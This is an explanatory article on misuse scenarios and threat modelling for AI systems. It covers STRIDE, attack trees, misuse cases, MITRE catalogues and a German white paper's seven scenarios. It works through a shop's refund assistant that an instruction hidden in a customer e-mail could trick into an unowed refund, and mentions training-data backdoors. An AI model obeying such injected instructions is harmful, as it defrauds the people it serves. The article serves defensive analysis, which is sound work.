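# Using misuse scenarios to find where AI systems can be attacked or abused

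## What misuse, entry points and scenarios are

Scenario-based threat analysis is a method for finding where someone could attack or abuse an AI system. Analysts write down, as concretely as they can, who might misuse the system, why, and by which steps, and then look for steps that its makers or operators could block early. The method is part of threat modelling, the structured search for what could go wrong in a system through deliberate action and what to do about it. Software engineers were doing threat modelling by the late 1990s, and the AI versions take most of their vocabulary from that work.

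An analysis of misuse scenarios looks for entry points, the places in a system, its data, its surroundings or its organisation where misuse can begin. In 2020, an artist loaded 99 mobile phones into a handcart, and a mapping service displayed a traffic jam that did not exist. The artist did not need to break into the service, because it inferred congestion from phones and a cartful of them resembled a queue of cars closely enough. The entry point was the incoming phone data. *KI-Systeme schützen, Missbrauch verhindern* mentions this case. Beyerer, Müller-Quade and other experts wrote the white paper in 2022 for Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert platform on AI.

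### What counts as misuse

The white paper defines misuse as using an AI system against its purpose in a way that violates fundamental values: bodily and mental integrity, democratic freedoms and rights, privacy, property or the environment. Any use against a system's purpose is a repurposing, which may be harmless or even welcome, but only a harmful repurposing is misuse. *Protecting AI systems, preventing misuse*, the official English summary by Beyerer and Müller-Quade, shortens the definition to "misappropriation with negative consequences". The artist's cart is a borderline case because it did little damage. A shopkeeper who used the same trick to steer traffic away from a competitor would clearly be committing misuse.

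Beyerer and Müller-Quade illustrate the difference with software that analyses video and flags unusual movements. A handball or football team could use it on recordings of its own matches to spot when a player has a slight injury, so that the coaches can take the player off to spare them for the next game. A government could use the same software in public squares to find and follow minorities or dissidents, and Beyerer and Müller-Quade point to the Chinese state's use of AI to monitor its Muslim minority.

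However, a government that buys a camera system to track a minority is using it as the buyer intended, so this example counts as misuse only if "purpose" means the developers' purpose. The authors seem to accept this, since their list of possible perpetrators includes the organisation that runs the AI system, such as an employer who constantly monitors each employee's performance. A threat actor can therefore be the system's lawful operator.

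Vassilev, in a presentation published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes misuse more narrowly, as deliberately circumventing the technical restrictions that the owner of a generative AI system has placed on its use. This is easier to test for, because there are specific restrictions to check against. But it excludes the overbearing employer, who as the system's owner can hardly circumvent their own restrictions, and any harmful use that the owner never thought to forbid. The German definition is therefore better suited to a search meant to find overlooked openings.

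### Entry points and scenarios

An entry point (in German *Einfallstor*, a gateway for an intruder) can be outside the software. Beyerer and Müller-Quade draw the AI system in the middle of a diagram, surrounded by the person who gives it tasks, its physical environment, and the channels for communication, supplies and monitoring. They treat each of these as a possible target. They also count people as entry points, which an organisation can make harder to exploit by teaching its staff how someone might abuse the systems they work with. Weak points can arise at any stage of a system's life, from design, when someone might build in a back door, to disposal.

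AI systems add an entry point that older software mostly lacked. A conventional program treats an outside document as data. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that a generative model takes in conversation and instructions as a single stream, so text in a document can act as a command. Security people call this prompt injection. Microsoft advises keeping the system's own instructions clearly separate from untrusted content, and treating every boundary where outside data can influence the model's prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default.

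A scenario describes a particular person using an entry point. McDermott and Fox (1999), in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, defined a scenario as a description of a specific interaction between particular individuals. In their example, Mary Smith puts her card into a cash machine, types her PIN and learns that she has $1,329.67 in her account. A misuse scenario is just as specific, naming an actor, a motive, a target, the actor's steps and the resulting harm. The worry that "terrorists could hack drones" becomes easier to investigate once someone writes down which control room the attackers enter, what they change there and who gets hurt, because people can then inspect that control room.

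### AI as target and as tool

In a scenario, an AI system may be the target, when an attacker corrupts it, steals from it or makes it fail. It may also be the tool, when it works much as its makers built it but somebody uses it for a harmful aim. *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, a review of literature and incidents by Blauth, Gstrein and Zwitter, makes a similar distinction. Under malicious abuse of AI, it lists integrity attacks, which corrupt a system's workings, and membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, along with unintended outcomes and algorithmic trading. Under malicious use, it lists social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information), fake news, hacking and autonomous weapons. The distinction is not entirely clean, since algorithmic trading, for example, looks more like a use of AI than an attack on it.

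The distinction matters because it affects who can close the entry point. A hospital can guard its own diagnostic system against tampering, but it can't control the language model that a stranger uses to write fraudulent e-mails to its staff. For protection against those e-mails, it has to rely on the model's provider or on its own mail filters and habits.

In many serious scenarios, an AI system is both a target and a weapon. In one of the white paper's seven scenarios, a swarm of AI-controlled drones watches over a football World Cup final. Hackers get malicious software into the stadium's operations centre, and after half-time the drones descend into the crowd. The drone system is the target until the software takes effect, and then the drones become the weapon. Defenders can therefore intervene at two points. They can secure the operations centre, and they can build into each drone a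 certified rule, isolated from the rest of its software, against coming within five metres of a person. The rule still protects spectators if the operations centre is compromised.

### Why deliberate misuse needs its own analysis

People also cause harm with AI systems without meaning to. Microsoft lists the common patterns as accidental misuse: users overestimate what a system can do, apply its output outside the context it was meant for, or accept wrong answers because the design makes errors hard to spot. In some systems, these failures may well do more damage than any attacker. But an attacker who finds one way closed looks for another, while accidental failures don't shift in response to a fix. Engineers can measure how fast a brake wears out, for example, and repairing it does not make the steering more likely to fail.

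In *Attack Trees* (1999), the security specialist Bruce Schneier looked at PGP, an e-mail encryption program whose users liked to argue about how long their keys should be. For an attacker who wants to read someone's mail, recording the victim's keystrokes is far easier than breaking the encryption. Schneier compared lengthening the key to planting one enormous stake and hoping that the enemy runs into it, when a lower palisade all the way round would protect more.

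Past frequencies are a poor guide to future attacks, since attackers may try something new precisely because defenders closed off the usual route. Analysts therefore also need to re-examine each protective measure from the attacker's point of view. Alexander's *Misuse Cases Help to Elicit Non-Functional Requirements* describes a procedure for this, in which analysts examine use and misuse in a game-like sequence. Beyerer and Müller-Quade likewise tell analysts to put themselves in the perpetrator's position and ask what needs protecting, which attacks are conceivable, and which measures are possible, appropriate and permissible.

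Misuse analysis and accident prevention use different methods, but engineers need both. Beyerer and Müller-Quade point out that a complex system, such as a network of self-driving cars, can only be safe against accidents if it is also secure against attackers.

### Where the method comes from

Much of the toolkit dates from a single year. In April 1999 two Microsoft employees, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, proposed that every product team at the company check its designs against six types of threat. The initials spell STRIDE:

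- spoofing, or passing oneself off as another user;
- tampering with data;
- repudiability, which lets a wrongdoer deny an act because nobody can trace it;
- information disclosure;
- denial of service, or making a system unusable;
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights that one should not have.

Kohnfelder and Garg reasoned that a sophisticated attack is a chain of several steps, and that a system is typically no more secure than the weakest link in that chain. They also distinguished three terms that people tend to confuse. A threat is something undesirable that could happen, a vulnerability is the flaw that makes it possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. According to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, their paper appeared in an internal Microsoft journal and was not public for more than a decade.

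STRIDE gives a team a list of threat categories to work through, so that it does not have to rely on whatever attacks come to mind. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* notes that each category comes with its own set of remedies, but that the categories overlap heavily. The handcart full of phones suggests another limit. An analyst could file that attack under spoofing or tampering, but neither fits well, because the phones were real and were on the street, and only the service's inference from them was false.

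McDermott and Fox's abuse cases, published the same year, add the actor and the harm. An abuse case is an interaction between an actor and a system that ends in actual damage. An intruder learning a secret key is not yet an abuse case, because nobody has done anything with the key, but it becomes one when the intruder posts the key on a public website. McDermott and Fox describe each actor by resources, skills and long-term objectives, and they give the malicious insider a separate role. In their model of a teaching laboratory, "Student" and "Malicious Student" are different actors even if the same person might fill both roles. They separated the roles partly because some customers dislike talk of insider threats.

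Schneier's attack trees followed in December and add an orderly way to lay out alternatives. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches, which split into the steps each way requires. To open a safe, a thief may pick the lock, cut the door or learn the combination, perhaps by bribing the owner. Analysts can attach costs or odds to the branches and calculate the easiest way in. Which branches deserve attention depends on the attacker, since organised criminals will pay for an expensive attack and risk prison, while bored graduate students seldom resort to bribery.

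Misuse cases link what a system is for to how people can use it to cause harm. In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, Sindre and Opdahl inverted the use case, a standard description of something a system should do for a user. A misuse case is a completed sequence of actions that ends in loss for the organisation or one of its stakeholders, and the person who starts it is called a mis-actor. McDermott and Fox had kept abuse on separate diagrams, but Sindre and Opdahl drew use and misuse together because many threats work largely through a system's normal functions, as when an attacker floods an online shop with requests. They advised analysts to describe the ordinary uses first, because there must be something to use before it can be misused.

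All four of these approaches depend on the imagination of whoever applies them. MITRE ATT&CK adds a record of what attackers have done. In 2013 MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, ran an exercise in which one team attacked a network and another defended it. The project's leader recalled in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital* (2023) that observers saw the attacking team behave unlike any real adversary, and that the teams had no shared language for saying so. The remedy began as a spreadsheet of intrusion techniques. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes the catalogue that grew from it, which lists tactics, an attacker's short-term aims during an intrusion, and techniques, the means of achieving them. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. By October 2026, according to MITRE's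 *Updates* (2026), the part covering company networks had 227 techniques under 15 tactics, including new AI-focused and AI-enabled ones, and the whole catalogue included an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

A catalogue of observed behaviour will always lag behind the newest attacks. Strom and colleagues warn against using ATT&CK as a checklist, because covering every technique is unrealistic and adversaries keep changing how they carry out each one.

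In 2018, after a two-day workshop in Oxford, 26 authors from 14 institutions published a 100-page report on malicious uses of AI. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, summed up its question as how to forecast, prevent and, where necessary, mitigate the harm. NIST (2025) has published a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, sorted by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. MITRE maintains ATLAS, a sister catalogue to ATT&CK that covers attacks on AI systems. Its entries come from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by security researchers, so an entry does not always mean that a criminal has used the technique. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project that began in 2024, and a filter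 that lets users tell emerging threats from mature ones.

### What could show that it works

The founders of the method made modest claims for it. McDermott and Fox wrote of their "limited experience", and Schneier acknowledged that there is always a chance an analyst will forget an attack. Microsoft says that nobody can anticipate every misuse of an AI system. Evidence is therefore needed to judge whether writing scenarios finds real entry points, and finds them early enough to matter.

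Scenarios that experts have already written are the easiest evidence to find. They show what the method produces, but a plausible scenario doesn't prove that the attack would work or that anyone would try it. Controlled experiments can compare methods by giving comparable groups the same system and different methods, then counting the threats each group finds. Experts can also put numbers on a scenario's steps, which shows where they disagree even when nobody can yet tell who is right. Records from deployed systems show real misuse, but only what the provider notices. For example, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, used ATT&CK's categories to sort real attacks that the AI company Anthropic had investigated. Occasionally, a single incident is documented well enough to compare, step by step, with a scenario written before it happened.

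## How a scenario is taken apart to find entry points

Taking a misuse scenario apart means splitting its story into steps and asking, at each step, where the attacker gets in and who could stop it. An invented example makes the procedure easier to follow. An online shop has an AI assistant that reads customers' e-mails and issues refunds, and the owners want to know how somebody could cheat it. They would work through these steps:

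1. List what needs protecting: the system, its task and its surroundings.
2. Choose the actors and give each one a motive.
3. Walk through the system's life, from design to disposal.
4. Write the scenario down.
5. Split it into steps.
6. Mark the entry point that each step uses.
7. Look for steps that several routes share.
8. Choose protective measures.
9. Start again when the system changes.

Published procedures group these steps differently. In Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, for example, teams list what they want to protect and map the real system before turning to misuse scenarios. Practitioners disagree mostly about where to start. A team can begin with what it wants to protect, the people who might attack, or a diagram of how data moves through the system, but each starting point tends to miss something.

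### Starting from what needs protecting

Security people call the things worth protecting assets. The shop's most obvious assets are money and customers' personal data. Microsoft recommends starting with assets when analyzing AI systems, and adds less tangible ones, such as users' trust in the system's output and the integrity of its instructions and of an agent's actions. (An agent is an AI system that carries out several steps with tools and little human direction.) Microsoft also wants teams to write down what the system must never do. The shop might decide that its assistant must never refund more than the customer paid.

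The list should also include the shop's mail server, its payment provider, the company that supplies the language model, and the employees who can change the assistant's settings, because the shop depends on all of them. A European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires an inventory of assets and the connections between them.

Some assets matter mainly because they help an attacker reach others. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) sorts the assets of an AI system into eight types. The obvious ones are inputs, outputs, datasets and the model's parameters. The other four are the details that accompany an output (such as confidence scores), the training settings, the test criteria and the test results. A thief who reads the shop's test results, for example, learns which tricks worked on the assistant.

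Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel also distinguish nine degrees of access that an attacker might gain over an asset. One of them, "contribute", means that the attacker can add to an asset but not read it. A customer can't see the shop's instructions to its assistant, but every e-mail the customer sends adds text that the model processes alongside those instructions, which is enough for a prompt injection.

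Shostack (2014), in *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, argued that a list of assets doesn't lead anyone to threats. His example was a retail bank, where money only really moves in the general ledger, but almost every other system, from the website to the tax calculators, has some access to it. A team that traces everywhere the money could move ends up drawing the software anyway, at greater expense. Gunnar Peterson, a reviewer of Shostack's book on threat modelling, had argued, by contrast, that talking about assets in a bank or a healthcare company involves more of the organisation and makes it easier to link threats to business losses. Shostack agreed about the link to losses, but found that assets usually become useful after a team has found a flaw. In a later post, *Assets, Again*, he complained that the word covers things you want to protect, things attackers want, and stepping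 stones.

Peterson's case is probably stronger for an AI assistant than for ordinary software. Nobody draws customers' trust as a box in a diagram, but a team that lists it will at least ask what happens if the assistant lies to customers in the shop's name. However, the list doesn't show how someone could make the assistant lie.

### Starting from the people who might attack

In *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, Shostack wrote that starting from attackers suits a defender facing a foreign army with a known doctrine better than one facing a loose group of anonymous hackers. He doubted that people can learn to "think like an attacker" as a repeatable process, and suggested that teams that want to start from attackers use a small standard set of written attacker profiles.

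Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), proposes a common format for such profiles. It is mainly about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer can't recall these models or see how people use them, so it has to think about attackers before the release. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that they describe the attacker very unevenly. Magic imagines someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million worth of computing. Other policies give only labels such as "well-resourced" or "terrorists", and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe the attacker at all.

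Zhang grades an actor on six attributes. Infrastructure has four tiers and the others have five, which makes 29 in total.

| Attribute | What it measures | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill in using or altering AI models | Writes prompts in existing interfaces | Redefines what the field thinks possible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field, without AI's help | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
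| Organisational capacity | How the people involved work together | One to four people who do everything | Institution with 100 or more members |
| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and access already in hand | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities |
| Financial capacity | Money to acquire more | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Duration, including preparation | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

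The money tiers are based on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, whereas the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million (in 2026 dollars) producing the nerve agent sarin. The time tiers have a weaker basis. Zhang combines data on how long terrorists planned with data on how long hackers stayed inside a network before anyone noticed, and acknowledges that these are different phases of an attack.

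A profile can separate actors who might otherwise both be labelled "moderately capable". One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, with access to a university laboratory, several months to spare and less than $1,000. Another is a criminal group of five with moderate funds and a time horizon of up to a week. The graduate already knows the science and would mainly want help with planning, while the criminals lack knowledge about their target. A developer that only tests how well its model answers factual questions would therefore learn more about the risk the criminals pose than about the risk the graduate poses.

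Zhang's own examples fit the tier definitions only loosely, so two analysts could easily grade the same person differently. Zhang puts the graduate in the second tier of technical sophistication, defined as running and controlling one's own model, even though the graduate has little experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces. The criminals get a tier defined by ownership, although they rent their infrastructure.

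The taxonomy covers what actors can do but not what they want. A scenario needs both, and the UK government's *Performing threat modelling* tells teams to gather information on motivation, intent and capability before the modelling starts. The shop's most likely attacker is a customer who wants to keep the goods and get the money back. This person would rank near the bottom of every row in the table and needs only an e-mail account. An employee with a grudge would rank similarly, except that access through a job counts as a higher tier of infrastructure. But the employee also knows which refunds nobody checks, which may matter more than the rest of the profile.

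A team that starts from actors will miss any actor it leaves off its list. Insiders are an obvious gap, because some organisations dislike discussing them. McDermott and Fox noticed this reluctance in 1999.

### Starting from a diagram

Shostack himself prefers to draw the software. In his diagrams, circles stand for code, boxes for people and outside systems, and dotted lines for trust boundaries, where data or commands pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. The team then asks what could go wrong with each element, and uses the six STRIDE categories when it gets stuck. In the shop's diagram, an arrow from the customer to the assistant crosses a dotted line, and so does an arrow from the staff login page to the assistant's settings. Both crossings are entry points that the developers could find without much training in security.

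These diagrams are popular because they are simple, but their simplicity also limits them. Sion, Yskout and colleagues note in *Security Threat Modeling* that data flow diagrams have only five types of element, which they say has significant drawbacks. A team following the system-focused approach in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Focused Approaches* looks at little besides processes, data stores, data flows, external entities and trust boundaries. Faily, Scandariato and colleagues (2020) write in *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis* that the diagrams carry too little meaning to reason about easily, but that enriching them could make them too complicated for people to adopt. The finished software may also differ from the diagram. Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr (2006) warned in *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* that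 informal diagrams may not show every entry point in the implementation. Data flow diagrams may also add little when a team has other diagrams. *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (2025) reports that when students had a sequence diagram, which shows who sends what to whom and in what order, also having a data flow diagram had no significant effect on how well they told real threats from fabricated ones.

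In a diagram of an AI system, the arrow for a customer's e-mail looks the same whether the model treats the text as information or follows it as instructions. Microsoft therefore wants teams to trace how the system assembles its prompt from instructions, memory and outside documents, and to treat that assembly as a security boundary. A diagram is also little help against a customer who falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, because every arrow still carries the kind of data it should.

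Diagrams usually show a system as it runs, so a team also needs to walk through the rest of its life. ETSI divides this into design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. One way to open the safe in Schneier's attack tree is to install it badly on purpose and come back later, which nobody would find by studying how a properly installed safe works. For the shop, the walk might go like this:

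- In design, someone decides whether the assistant needs the power to issue refunds at all.
- In development, the team may train it on old e-mails, some of which came from fraudsters.
- In deployment, strangers start writing to it.
- In maintenance, somebody edits the refund policy that it reads.
- At the end of its life, the shop switches it off but may forget to cancel its access to the payment system.

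The same asset can be open to attack at one stage but not another. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to change training data while a developer collects it, whereas the training process only needs to read the data, and the deployed system doesn't contain the dataset. But the model may have memorised parts of the data, so they could still leak after the developer has secured the original dataset.

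Each starting point misses different entry points, so a team probably gains more from trying a second starting point than from pursuing the first more thoroughly. The people who built the shop's assistant could begin with the diagram, which they know best, and then go through the assets and actors one by one, looking for entry points.

### From a story to a tree

The shop's first scenario might involve a customer who wants to keep the headphones she bought without paying for them. She emails a complaint about a late delivery, with a hidden instruction to refund the order. The assistant issues the refund, nobody reviews it, and the shop loses the price of the headphones. In the second scenario, a thief gets an employee's login, uses it to lift the assistant's refund limits, and has the assistant issue a refund the shop doesn't owe.

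The first route enters through the text of customers' e-mails, and the second through the staff login. Each could be split much further, since any login can fail in several ways. Shostack advises going broad before going deep. A house with no locks on its doors, for example, needs them before it needs protection against a burglar who cuts the alarm's telephone wire. The shop can stop splitting a step once it points to a specific place where someone could address the problem.

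Both stories then fit into one attack tree. Schneier distinguishes two kinds of branching. At an OR node, any one of the branches is enough for the attacker, and at an AND node, the attacker needs them all. With probabilities attached, the shop's tree looks like this:

- **Goal: a refund that the shop does not owe** (AND)
  - The assistant issues the refund (OR)
    - Route one: it obeys an instruction hidden in an e-mail, a = 0.2
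    - Route two: a thief uses a staff login, b = 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 (AND)
      - The thief obtains a working login, 0.05
      - The thief uses it to lift the limits, 0.8
  - The refund passes unchecked, c = 0.9

A defender can block an AND node by blocking any one of its branches, but has to block every branch of an OR node. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe an attacker who uses a back door to get forbidden advertisements past an automatic filter. The attacker has to slip doctored examples into the filter's training data and later submit an advertisement that contains the matching trigger. The attack needs both steps, so it fails if the training data is clean or if the attacker can't buy the advertising space.

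### Calculating with the tree

Schneier began by marking each step as possible or impossible and then turned to costs. An AND node costs the attacker the sum of its branches, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch. Probabilities need slightly different rules. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through an AND node is the product of its branches. For an OR node, one multiplies the chances of failure and subtracts the result from one. The chance that the thief succeeds, trying each route once, is then

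P = c[1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)].

Route one fails with probability 0.8 and route two with probability 0.96, so both fail with probability 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.768, and at least one works with probability 1 − 0.768 = 0.232. (Adding 0.2 and 0.04 gives 0.24, which is slightly too high because it counts twice the cases where both work.) Multiplying by the 0.9 chance that nobody checks the refund gives P ≈ 0.21.

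In a real analysis, the inputs would come from tests, records or expert estimates. But even invented numbers show how the structure of a tree affects the value of a measure:

| What the shop changes | P |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.21 |
| Makes staff logins impossible to steal (b = 0) | 0.18 |
| Halves the chance that the assistant obeys a hidden instruction (a = 0.1) | 0.12 |
| Stops hidden instructions altogether (a = 0) | 0.036 |
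| Checks refunds, so that only one in ten bad ones passes (c = 0.1) | 0.023 |

An imperfect check on refunds does better than a perfect defence against hidden instructions, because both routes pass through the check. This is why it helps to look for shared steps before choosing measures. Microsoft recommends confirmation for high-risk actions, but lists delays and the work of human review among the trade-offs. An employee who has to approve hundreds of refund requests a day may also stop reading them, and c would then gradually rise again.

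The remaining 0.023 is the shop's residual risk per attempt, meaning the risk left after protective measures are in place. The chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.023)²⁰, or about 37%, and a thief can easily send twenty e-mails. The shop therefore has to limit attempts as well. Blocking a customer after three attempts lowers the chance to about 7%, although a limit per customer achieves little if the thief can keep opening new accounts. ETSI similarly requires developers who let outsiders query a model through a programming interface to apply controls against attacks by that route, and its standard gives a limit on the rate of access as an example.

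Microsoft points out that a failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a system used worldwide. Multiplying a severe impact by a low likelihood can therefore make a threat look safe to ignore. Microsoft would rather teams prioritize threats by impact and use likelihood only to decide how to respond, for example with automatic controls for frequent failures and human review for rare ones.

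### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the steps are independent. In the shop, c is the chance that a refund passes unchecked, whichever route led to it. But a stolen staff login might also let the thief approve refunds, making the new check useless against route two. With c = 0.1 on route one and c = 1 on route two, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.1)(1 − 0.04), or about 0.059, which is two and a half times what the simple formula gives.

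Route one can also undermine the check. If the employee who approves refunds relies on the assistant's summary, an instruction that fools the assistant may also make it write a convincing summary, so the employee should look at the order records instead. The twenty attempts may not be independent either, since twenty copies of one e-mail would probably all succeed or all fail. A thief who learns from each refusal may have a considerably better chance than 37%.

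Attackers also adapt to the defence. Suppose the shop has no check yet, but improves its assistant until a is only 0.01. If thieves don't adapt, P falls to about 0.045. But thieves who notice the improvement turn to the employees' logins, and if the extra effort raises their chance of obtaining one from 0.05 to 0.25, P goes back up to 0.19. A tree can represent this switching if the analyst recalculates it with the attacker's response in mind. Schneier gives the example of a safe that is cheapest to attack by paying a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person more might raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, but the cost of the whole attack would rise only to $60,000, because the thief would switch to threats, which cost that much.

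Routes that nobody listed are a harder problem, because the formula gives them a probability of zero. Suppose the shop's assistant can also send gift vouchers to unhappy customers, but nobody thought of vouchers when drawing the tree, and the new check only covers refunds. If a thief has a one in ten chance of talking the assistant into a voucher, the true chance of losing money is about 0.12, roughly five times the 0.023 in the table. More precise estimates of a, b and c would not have revealed the missing route.

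To find missing routes, Schneier suggests giving the tree to someone else, letting them add what they can think of, and repeating this, possibly over several months. Catalogues of known attacks also help. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have built software that compares a library of attacks with a map of what an attacker could gain over each asset in a product. It can find combinations of weaknesses that people in separate teams would overlook, but only for attacks already in the library.

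Another partial answer is to place a measure as close to the harm as possible. If the shop checks everything of value that leaves it, including vouchers, the check will also stop some thefts that start in ways nobody imagined. Microsoft also recommends logs, so that a team can discover misuse it did not foresee and trace how it happened.

### When the system changes

The UK's Government Digital Service says in its guide *Threat modelling* that this work is best done in the design phase but should continue afterwards. ETSI requires developers and operators to deal with the security risks whenever they add or update a setting, at any stage of the system's life.

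Small changes can matter because they move a trust boundary. Shostack describes a program whose settings an administrator typed in by hand until the developers let it fetch them from a network directory. The settings may be the same as before, but they now come from outside, so the program has to check data it used to trust.

The shop would face something similar if it let customers send photographs of damaged goods, since a picture can contain text and the assistant may read it. This entry point may exist even if the shop doesn't use it, because an attachment could still reach the language model if the model can process images and nobody has switched that ability off. ETSI requires developers to manage the risk from such superfluous functions, and gives the example of a model that handles several kinds of input in a system that needs only one.

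The product can also change without the shop doing anything. Its supplier may replace the language model with a version that is better or worse at ignoring instructions in e-mails, so a is no longer 0.2. ETSI says that developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. The shop can still reuse some of its analysis. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues keep their map of the product separate from their library of attacks, so a newly discovered attack requires a new library entry but no new map. If the shop adds photographs, it has to redraw that part of the map but can keep the library.

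## Scenarios written by experts

Beyerer, Müller-Quade and their co-authors describe seven misuse scenarios in their white paper, each in two versions. In the worst case, nobody has taken precautions and the misuse succeeds. In the best case, the same people attempt the same misuse, but suitable measures stop them.

| Scenario | Actor | Entry point | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ matching | Patient who hires a hacker | Laboratory's information system | Access logs, conventional laboratory test |
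| Driverless car as a weapon | Terrorist organisation | Car's data link to other vehicles and systems | Rules that nobody can overwrite, manual switch to a safe state, anomaly detection |
| Falsified traffic data | Attacker who wants chaos | Traffic control centre | Anomaly detection |
| Underwater drones in a harbour | Militant group | Drones' hulls | Hull scans, anomaly detection |
| Drones over a stadium | Hackers | Operations centre | Isolated rule set, anomaly detection |
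| Forged e-mail from a chief executive | Criminal group | Accounts department's inbox | AI-based spam filter, staff training |
| Monitoring of employees | The company itself | Data that tools collect about workers | Anonymisation, works agreement |

Anomaly detection means software that learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when something departs from it.

Nobody in the seven stories gets in by tampering with a trained model. In the harbour scenario, a militant group catches several of the AI-controlled drones that survey the basins in Rotterdam, attaches time-delayed charges to them and releases them to continue surveying. Two months later the charges explode, and a ship sinks in one of the main channels. The drones' software works correctly throughout, so testing it would have revealed nothing. The countermeasures are physical checks of each drone. A sonar or laser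 scan compares its hull with the design data, for example when it returns to its underwater garage, and its own sensors register a change in weight.

In the e-mail scenario, the only AI involved in the attack belongs to the criminals. They use a language model and samples of the chief executive's writing from interviews and press releases to produce a message that the accounts staff believe. The company can filter its mail and teach employees to write to the executive's usual address, instead of replying, when they doubt a message.

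A list written today would probably differ somewhat. The white paper came out in March 2022, months before ChatGPT, and none of its scenarios involves prompt injection.

### The kidney patient

In the organ-matching scenario, set in 2030, a man with chronic kidney failure is waiting for a donor kidney. A laboratory sequences the genetic profile of his immune cells, and an AI system uses it to predict how likely his body is to form antibodies against a particular kidney. The man hires a hacker to falsify this profile and the data on how well his kidneys still work.

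In the worst case, malicious software gets into the laboratory's information system. It changes the man's values little by little, requesting a new prediction each time, until the predicted compatibility reaches 95%. He moves ahead of people on the waiting list who need a kidney more urgently. The transplant centre relies on the prediction alone and operates. Complications follow within days, and the drugs that suppress his immune system make him vulnerable to infections. He loses the kidney and returns to dialysis.

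In the best case, the laboratory's access logs show an unusual number of requests at night, many from a single source that keeps sending almost identical genetic data. The AI system also explains its prediction in detail, which draws attention to how briefly the man has been on the list. His kidney specialist, when asked, says that his kidneys still work fairly well. The transplant centre then orders a lymphocytotoxicity test (LCT), a conventional test for signs that the recipient will reject the organ. It shows a strong immune reaction, and the kidney goes to someone else.

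The worst case leaves out safeguards that hospitals already have, so the gap between the two endings exaggerates how much the proposed measures contribute to the happy one. Beyerer and Müller-Quade note that doctors normally check such a result independently and that laboratories already carry out the LCT before kidney transplants.

The test also has to be independent of the information system. The transplant centre orders it from the laboratory, and if the result passes through the same system, the malicious software could change that result as well.

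The patient's plan is also odd, because faking his compatibility would get him a kidney that his own body will attack. He would do better to fake only the urgency of his case. The LCT would not expose that, since the organ might suit him well, and the hospital would depend on the specialist who knows the true state of his kidneys. This small change to the scenario changes which measure matters most.

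### The altitude value

In the stadium scenario, the hackers bring malware into the operations centre on a doctored memory chip. The malware changes one number, the reference level for the drones' altitude (in German *Normalnull*, roughly mean sea level). The operations centre routinely sends updates of this number to all its systems. When the false value arrives shortly after half-time, every drone descends 200 metres into the crowd.

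Each drone works correctly but follows a wrong number from a source its designers trusted. The rule against coming within five metres of a person helps because it doesn't depend on that number. Ultrasonic or radar sensors measure the distance to people and to the ground directly, and the rule makes the drone brake when the distance becomes too small. Beyerer and Müller-Quade want the rule set to be impossible to reprogram, and ideally a different manufacturer would develop and install it. A flaw in one company's product would then be less likely to disable both the drone and its safeguard.

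Five metres may not be enough, though. A drone that descends at speed v and brakes with deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). With a deceleration of 10 m/s², that is 5 metres at 10 m/s and 20 metres at 20 m/s. At the higher speed, a drone that began to brake five metres above the spectators would still hit them at about 17 m/s. The scenario gives no speeds. Engineers who wanted to use the rule would have to limit how fast the drones can descend, or make them brake earlier.

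Beyerer and Müller-Quade also consider temporarily suspending such restrictions when someone's life is in danger. A drone that brings a defibrillator, for example, has to come close to people. But any mechanism for suspending the restrictions is a new entry point, and the hackers in the operations centre would look for it.

### The employer

In the workplace scenario, a company misuses data from its own tools, so nobody has to break in. The company equips its production line with self-learning tools that record each worker's steps, routines and mental state in order to adapt to that worker. It then turns the data into individual profiles. In the worst case, it monitors its workers permanently, forecasts their performance, links their pay to the data and draws false conclusions that lead to discrimination.

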